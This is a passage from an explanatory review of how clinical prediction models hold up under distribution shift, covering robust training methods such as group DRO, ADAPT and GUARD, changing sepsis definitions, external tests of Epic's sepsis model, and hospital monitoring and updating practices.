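| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016 and 1,500 unlabelled newer records | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
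| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The fourth row shows a method that matches distributions across periods, not group DRO. It raised one fewer false alarm than ordinary training on the same years. A model trained on current patients raised six fewer, but missed one more case of sepsis.

Group DRO's weak result is unsurprising because its uncertainty set contains only mixtures of the earlier periods. If a relation between inputs and outcomes keeps moving in one direction, the next period won't match any of those mixtures. Training for the worst period may even give the most weight to the oldest data, if those patients are the hardest to predict.

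Before this study, clinical researchers had mostly dealt with changes over time by repairing models afterwards. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) found only 15 clinical studies that had tried to counter such changes, none of which used DRO. Twelve refitted the model on newer data, seven adjusted its predicted probabilities, and six updated it step by step.

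All 11 studies in the review that evaluated calibration found that it had worsened, but only three of the 12 that evaluated discrimination (usually by AUC) found a decline. All three used data from the Boston hospital that also supplied MIMIC-IV, so the AUC losses in the 2022 comparison may be larger than most hospitals would see. Adjusting the predicted probabilities restored calibration in every study that tried it, but often did not improve discrimination.

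One of the few successes in preserving discrimination came from a more practical step, grouping record codes by clinical concept. When the Boston hospital changed its record-keeping system, models lost accuracy because the same measurement now had a different code. Having experts group the codes by hand reduced the loss, but mapping them automatically did not.

### Several things change at once

An uncertainty set usually allows one kind of change, but a new clinic may differ in several ways at once. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, developed a test to find which parts of the data have changed. The user draws a causal graph. For each variable, the method weights the patients so that the variable's direct causes have the same distribution in both settings, then checks whether the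 variable's own distribution still differs. To test whether eczema has become rarer, for example, it compares groups of patients with the same mix of ages and sexes.

They applied it to a network that recognises skin conditions from photographs. The network was about equally accurate for all age groups on patients from two American states, with a largest gap of 1.05 percentage points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the gap was 12.86 points. The tests found three changes:

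- The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40.
- Three conditions differed in frequency even among patients of the same age and sex.
- The images differed even among patients with the same condition, age and sex. For one common growth in women over 65, the median number of photographs per case was five in Colombia and three in the United States.

Group DRO with age groups would cover only the first change. The other two generally alter the risk for a given image, age and sex, so a set limited to covariate shift would not include the Colombian population, however large the set's radius. A set wide enough to include all three changes might give a bound too loose to be useful.

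Their other example moved a model from general intensive-care units to cardiac ones within one hospital. The model predicted stays of more than three days. Patients' age and sex, other illnesses and treatments differed between the units. The tests found no direct change in the laboratory results and vital signs, or in the outcome with everything else held equal. In principle, that is a covariate shift, which reweighting on the inputs could cover. But the tests compare averages and can miss changes in small samples, so the risk may still have changed. With 59,351 inputs, some kinds of cardiac patient may also be extremely rare in the general units, and covering them would take a very large radius.

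Schrouff and colleagues trace these differences to the reason for admission, which the model did not receive. They did not test DRO, but they tried to correct the model's errors across age groups. The correction reduced the accuracy gap from 7 percentage points to 0.8 in the general units, but the gap in the cardiac units was 11.4 points after the correction.

### ADAPT: mixtures of past models

Some newer methods use data from current patients to narrow the uncertainty set. They no longer aim to predict well in settings where no data are available, but they can rule out old patterns that have clearly disappeared.

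Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, published such a method, ADAPT, in January 2026. The developer fits a separate regression model to each past year and one to the current year. Let $\hat\beta_t$ be the coefficients for year $t$. The uncertainty set contains the mixtures of these coefficients that still predict well enough for some held-out current patients:

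$$\mathcal{C}=\Big\{\beta=\sum_t\gamma_t\hat\beta_t:\ \gamma_t\ge0,\ \sum_t\gamma_t=1,\ \hat\ell(\beta)\le\tau\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat\ell(\beta)$ is the average loss on the held-out patients. The threshold $\tau$ is halfway between the loss of the current-year model and that of the best mixture of older models. ADAPT therefore needs data on recent patients with known outcomes, but it needs only the model coefficients from earlier years. It assumes the distribution of inputs will stay the same, so its declared protection covers only concept shift.

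ADAPT minimizes the worst-case excess loss compared with the current-year model. After an approximation, the solution is the member of $\mathcal{C}$ closest to the current-year model, so ADAPT returns the current-year model unchanged whenever it belongs to $\mathcal{C}$. Suppose the current-year model has a held-out loss of 0.24 and the best mixture of older models has 0.28. The threshold is then 0.26, and the current-year model is in the set. If the losses are swapped, the current-year model is outside the set, and ADAPT moves towards the older models until the loss falls to 0.26.

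So ADAPT alters the current-year model only when older data would improve predictions for current patients. It is probably better understood as a careful way to use older data than as protection against future changes. In the developers' simulations, its results also approached those of the current-year model as current data increased.

The main test was predicting suicide attempts within a year among patients with a mental health diagnosis. The data covered 412,943 patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Massachusetts, and 235,097 at Duke University's health system. The period included a change in diagnostic codes and the COVID-19 pandemic. Besides ordinary regression, the researchers tested TransGLM, which draws the current year's coefficients towards those of similar earlier years, and a version of the maximin method of Meinshausen and Bühlmann. The table gives mean AUCs.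 All the models were trained at Mass General Brigham, and those in the third and fourth columns were trained for years before 2020. The last column shows how much of its AUC above 0.5 an eight-year-old model lost at Mass General Brigham, compared with a new model of the same type.

| Method | Same year, Mass General Brigham | 2020, Mass General Brigham | 2020, Duke | Loss after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
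| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 0.800 | 7.65% |
| Ordinary, all years up to the current one | 0.800 | 0.846 | 0.771 | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.770 | 18.0% |
| Ordinary, current year only | 0.763 | 0.829 | 0.758 | over 17% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 5.16% |

On the 2020 patients, ADAPT's AUC was about 0.03 higher than the next-best method's, both at Mass General Brigham and at Duke. Maximin's performance declined most slowly over time, but its AUC was the lowest in every comparison, so its stability was of little use. The researchers had adapted Maximin to logistic regression for this study, so its poor results may not apply to SurvMaximin, a version for survival models.

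The study used 20 patients without an attempt for each patient with one and judged the models by AUC, so it does not show whether the predicted risks were accurate. The Duke data came from another health system, but the same team ran the test. Xiong and colleagues also acknowledge that mixtures of past and present models may not cover an unprecedented event such as a new pandemic.

### GUARD: giving less weight to uncertain sources

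Three of the same researchers followed ADAPT with GUARD in September 2026. GUARD updates a model that a hospital already uses, with data from a few current patients whose outcomes are known and many whose outcomes are unknown. Its uncertainty set keeps the current distribution of inputs and allows any mixture of the relations between inputs and outcomes found in the current data and in other periods or hospitals.

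Xiong and colleagues show why a plain worst-case objective fails here. They measure each candidate by its excess loss compared with the best update for current patients, so that update has zero excess loss everywhere. Any other candidate does worse on current patients, who are part of the uncertainty set, so its worst-case excess loss is above zero. The "robust" solution is therefore always the best update for current patients, and the other sources contribute nothing.

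GUARD avoids this by taking into account how precisely each source's coefficients are known. It chooses the weights $\gamma$ that minimise

$$\gamma^\top V\gamma+\lambda\,\|B\gamma-\beta_0\|^2,$$

where $B$ holds the coefficients from all sources, including the current one, $\beta_0$ is the current coefficient vector, $V$ measures the uncertainty in the estimates, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the result must follow current patients.

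Suppose the current estimate of a coefficient is 1.0 with a variance of 0.09, and an older estimate is 0.8 with a variance of 0.01. If the errors are independent and $\lambda=1$, the older source gets a weight of 0.64 and the combined coefficient is 0.87. If many more current patients reduced the variance of the current estimate to 0.01, the older source's weight would drop to 0.17 and the combined coefficient would be 0.97.

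As with ADAPT, the influence of the past fades as current data accumulate. GUARD also discounts mixtures that rely on uncertain estimates, so it no longer minimises the plain worst-case risk over its uncertainty set. This may well make it more accurate, but it weakens the worst-case guarantee.

In its clinical test, GUARD predicted disease activity in rheumatoid arthritis from more than a decade of health records. It reportedly stayed accurate over several years with only a few labelled records per year, while models fitted to current data alone and standard transfer methods deteriorated sharply. Borrowing from older data should help most when current labels are this scarce, and less when a hospital can label thousands of current records.

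## Which clinical changes escape the guarantee, and what is done about them?

Hospitals redefine diseases, adopt new treatments and change how staff record tests, and a prediction model can itself change how doctors treat patients. Most declared sets leave out at least some of these changes. Hospitals deal with them mainly by testing a model on their own patients before using it, monitoring it afterwards, and updating or withdrawing it when it fails.

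### A new definition or code for the outcome

Recorded cases of severe sepsis in US hospitals suddenly rose 2.8-fold when the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) cite this shift, among others, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*. They note that the reported death rate of these patients fell at the same time, so hospitals had probably begun to code milder cases as sepsis.

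For a model that predicts the recorded diagnosis, this is a concept shift, because the same test results now imply a higher probability of a sepsis code. Every input-only set assumes that $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same, so none of them includes this change. Mixtures of patients with and without sepsis don't include it either, because the newly coded patients were probably less ill than the earlier ones.

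In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) measured how much the definition matters by testing one model on the same patients under three definitions, using data from 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham. The model was version 2 of the sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software.

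| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The researchers trained the model on Sepsis-3, but its AUC was highest under SEP-1, so a new definition doesn't always make the ranking worse. Calibration is more sensitive to the definition, because predictions that matched the Sepsis-3 rate on average would be about two and a half times the SEP-1 rate.

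Switching from Sepsis-3 to SEP-1 changes the outcome label for between 1.7% and 4.1% of visits, depending on how much the two definitions overlap. A Wasserstein set can include this shift only if the developer gave label changes a finite transport cost, as in the earlier example that allowed the outcome to change for 5% of patients.

### New treatments and new diseases

Finlayson and colleagues also describe a model of cardiovascular risk that became miscalibrated over the years, mostly because doctors had begun to prescribe statins. In an invented example, patients with certain inputs have a 10% risk without statins, the drugs cut this risk by a quarter, and half of these patients take them. Their average risk is then 8.75%, but a model trained on older records still predicts 10%. This is again a concept shift, because the risk has changed for patients with the same inputs.

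Recording statin use would not have helped a developer whose data predated the drugs, because reweighting cannot add patients who are missing from the data. A new disease causes the same problem.

COVID-19 in US hospitals showed that a new disease can disrupt a model in more than one way. Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows* reports that total alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose by 43%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020. The study's researchers could explain the higher share of patients with alerts by cancelled planned operations, which left sicker patients in the wards. That part is a change in the mix of patients, which a reweighting set might well include, but a bound on the average loss doesn't limit how many alerts nurses have to answer.

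### Changes in what staff record, and when

Many models depend on staff habits. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which, for most laboratory tests, when doctors ordered the test mattered more in a predictive model than the result did. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "clinical presence" for the process that determines which values enter the record, and when.

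Let $X$ be the values that a full set of tests would show, $X^*$ the values in the record, $O$ the list of tests that staff carried out and $E$ the time since the last ones. In a clinical presence shift, $P(O, E)$ changes, while $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X, O, E)$ stay the same. The patients are no different from before, but both $P(X^*)$ and $P(Y \mid X^*)$ change. A model sees only the record, so for the model this is a covariate shift and a concept shift at once. It breaks the assumption that a given record always implies the same risk. (The hospital that starts testing everyone is an extreme case.)

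Jeanselme and colleagues argue against leaving recording patterns out of a model, which developers often do in the hope that it will transfer better. Their neural network predicts survival and, as extra tasks, when the next tests will take place and which ones staff will choose. They evaluated it on 31,692 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, where patients who went on to do well had fewer tests if they arrived at a weekend. They trained each type of model once on weekday patients and once on the same number of weekend patients, then tested both versions on other weekend patients. The "transfer loss" is the absolute difference between the two versions' C-indices.

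The average transfer loss was 0.011 for the new model, 0.011 for a model with the same inputs but no extra tasks, and 0.016 for one that ignored recording patterns. These differences are too small to settle the argument. Because transfer loss is an absolute difference, random error makes it positive even when nothing is lost. If the true loss were zero and the errors were normally distributed, the average would be about 1.3 times the standard deviation. The ratio was 1.2 for the new model and 1.3 for the one that ignored recording patterns, so both results are about what chance alone would produce.

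Jeanselme and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the extra tasks. If the tasks react independently to a tiny change in the records, the resulting change in loss is proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks. With three tasks, the loss would change 58% as much as with one. If all the tasks react in the same way, the extra tasks don't help. The researchers concede that differences between hospitals are unlikely to be tiny, and that they have no bound on the effect of a clinical presence shift.

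### Models that change the outcomes they predict

Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of death for each of 100 patients, and its alerts prompt early treatment that halves the risk. Fifteen of them die instead of 30. The model now appears to have overestimated the risk twofold, although it was right about what would have happened without the alerts. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will predict a 15% risk for such patients. That may be too low to trigger an alert, in which case 30 of the next 100 will die. Conversely, if doctors withhold treatment from patients whom a model gives little chance of survival, the resulting deaths will seem to confirm the prediction.

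The population that the model meets in use therefore depends on the model itself. With $Q(f)$ for the population that results from using model $f$, the guarantee requires

$$Q(f) \in \mathcal{U}.$$

A developer who has only records from before deployment has no data on how doctors will respond to the model, and therefore has little basis for deciding whether $\mathcal{U}$ is large enough. Retraining changes $f$, which in turn changes the population.

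The size of this effect is hard to measure in practice. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the Epic model while doctors were already receiving its alerts. They counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt both, so it can help produce the diagnosis it predicted. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, but this is only partly reassuring because the hospitals had previously used alerts from version 1, so both rates may include some diagnoses that alerts prompted.

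### The Epic sepsis model

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known case of poor transfer. It was a penalised logistic regression, not a DRO model, so its failure is not evidence against robust training. Epic built and tested it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and released it in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

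Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83.

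Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, whereas the researchers had looked for its clinical onset. Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input, so its predictions could depend on doctors already suspecting an infection.

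Later test results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, version 1 did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

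Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many decision trees, uses the Sepsis-3 definition, and lets each hospital retrain it on its own records. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
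| Score threshold that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

On the same patients, version 1 had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site. But the hospitals still differ so much that if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have found fewer than 60% of its cases. The AUCs also exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

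All four health systems had retrained the model locally, so the study doesn't show how well the basic version transfers. It also can't separate the effect of local training from that of the new design. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### Why a low expected loss can still mean harm

Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, argue that hospitals should judge a clinical model as they would a treatment, by whether patients do better with it than without it. One of their examples is a model that detects structural heart disease from an ECG. Developers know the true diagnosis only for patients who also had an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), but the model would be most useful for patients whom nobody has thought to scan.

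Suppose 30% of scanned patients have the disease, compared with 3% of everyone who has an ECG, and the model correctly classifies 90% of people with the disease and 90% of those without it. Its error is then 10% whatever the disease rate, so a worst-case bound of 10% holds for every mixture of sick and healthy patients. But 79% of the people it flags in the first population have the disease, compared with only 22% in the second. Nearly four in five follow-up scans in the second population would therefore be unnecessary, even though the guarantee still holds.

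A developer could reduce this problem by choosing a loss that counts false alarms more heavily, but a loss that compares predictions with outcomes doesn't measure whether treatment works. Suppose a ward can give extra care to 100 of its 200 patients. One group of 100 has a 50% risk of death that extra care cannot reduce, and the other has a 20% risk that extra care would halve. A model that predicts these risks exactly has the lowest possible expected loss for any mix of the two groups. Yet if the ward gives the extra care to the patients at highest risk, it prevents no deaths, whereas giving it to the other group would prevent ten.

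Doctors may also rely on a model too much. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Early studies suggested it helped radiologists, but some later studies found that radiologists performed worse with it.

Randomised trials measure such effects directly, but they are expensive. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend that developers first use past records to estimate what would have happened if doctors had acted on the model's predictions. As with Mandal's treatment rules, this works only if the records contain the reasons for past treatment decisions. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (2026) suggests designing such an analysis as if it were a randomised trial and specifying in advance what action follows each alert. The 2026 study of the Epic model did not measure whether the model's alerts saved lives.

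### Silent trials and monitoring

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on current patients without showing the results to doctors. Joshi and colleagues describe one for a model that predicts kidney obstruction in infants. The model's accuracy fell because the new patients differed in age, the proportions of left and right kidneys had changed, and the data had a different format. A developer would be unlikely to declare that combination in advance. The researchers add that comparing the new patients with the original ones beforehand could have saved the effort.

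Dutta and colleagues' study was also a silent trial. When they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a lactate test, the model's AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell to 0.75. At a threshold that found 82% of cases, the hospital would have had to evaluate about nine patients for each one with sepsis.

Unlike a worst-case estimate, a silent trial includes every difference between the old and new settings, whether or not anyone thought of it. But it cannot include changes that have yet to happen, or doctors' responses to the predictions, since doctors don't see them during the trial.

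Monitoring can reveal later changes, though often slowly. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month, 30 of whom develop sepsis, and its model misses 40% of them. With one month of data, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about plus or minus 18 percentage points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 5 points takes about a year of data. Small groups take longer still, and *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* warns that hospitals often don't record the characteristics that define the groups in which a model does badly.

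In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) looked for a faster signal of harmful shifts that doesn't require outcomes. Their data covered 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020, and their model predicted death in hospital within two weeks. Their monitor runs the model on an older sample and on recent patients, then tests whether the two sets of predictions are distributed differently.

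The monitor detected changes in how often one hospital used two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. Both changes affected the model's performance in several groups of patients. Among patients with respiratory disease, the AUC fell by 0.12. For COVID-19, the monitor found no shift over the pandemic period as a whole, but found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

A monitor of this kind can't detect a new treatment that lowers patients' risk without changing their recorded inputs, because the predictions stay the same. It also detected no shift in 2015, when two of the Toronto hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which can be positive for many reasons besides a heart attack. The switch may have been harmless for this model, but the lack of a detected shift doesn't prove that it was.

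### Repairing or withdrawing a model

The right repair depends on what has changed. If a new treatment lowers everyone's odds of the outcome by the same factor, recalibration is enough, because the ranking of patients is still correct. If the relation between inputs and outcome has changed for only some patients, the hospital needs to retrain the model. When nobody yet understands the problem, as in the first weeks of the pandemic, withdrawing the model or pausing its alerts may be the only safe choice.

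Subasri and colleagues simulated retraining on their past data and found that updating the model when the monitor detected a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. The best settings used the previous 60 days of data, and longer periods made the model overfit or lose what it had learned earlier.

They report that this raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving the model unchanged. A gain is plausible, but one this large is hard to believe and needs checking. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model's AUC would have had to fall to 0.56 or lower. Yet the researchers report AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the original model in five diagnosis groups, on test data from 2019 and 2020. They also seem to have chosen the update settings on the same period in which they measured the gain, which would make it look larger.

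The evidence for updating is still somewhat better than the evidence for robust training. In the 12-year test at the Boston hospital, adding newer records improved some predictions, while group DRO brought no dependable gain over ordinary training on the same records. Subasri and colleagues did not test robust training, but they cite Zhang and colleagues' comparison across regions and Pfohl and colleagues' comparison across patient groups as evidence that such methods have made little difference to predictions from hospital records.

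Robust training needs data from several settings or detailed knowledge of what may change, and it can reduce accuracy under ordinary conditions. But it needs nothing from the new hospital, which matters most when no data from there exist. Updating a model takes new work at each site. At Mass General Brigham, staff matched the Epic model's inputs to local records, trained it on about 250,000 past encounters and ran it silently for more than five months. A small hospital may never have that many encounters. Updating also produces a new model, so any worst-case bound must be recalculated.

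*Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* recommends combining preventive measures with repairs after performance has fallen, because each has limitations. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a committee of clinicians and technical staff should oversee this work, and that doctors and nurses should have a way to report predictions that no longer make sense.

### What regulators and reporting standards require

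Joshi and colleagues describe the FDA's principles of good machine-learning practice as requiring data that represent the intended patients, tests under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring after deployment, including control of retraining risks. The principles do not require developers to declare a set of shifts or report a worst case, even though the FDA funded research on estimating one.

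Developers can also give the FDA a predetermined change control plan, which describes how they intend to modify a model after authorisation and test each modification. Unlike an uncertainty set, which specifies changes in the data, the plan specifies changes to the model. Joshi and colleagues want developers to base these plans on how a modified model affects patients as well as on its performance. Subasri and colleagues think the rules for continually updated models still don't make clear what may change after authorisation.

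TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction model studies, does not specify which tests researchers should run. It requires them to explain how a model will fit into clinical care and why they chose their modelling approach. The Toronto study and both 2026 studies of the Epic model followed it, but none declared a set of shifts or estimated a worst case. Joshi and colleagues propose that TRIPOD+AI also require researchers to explain how the intended clinical use justifies the model's design. For a robust model, that would include explaining why the developer expects the declared shifts at the hospitals that will use it.
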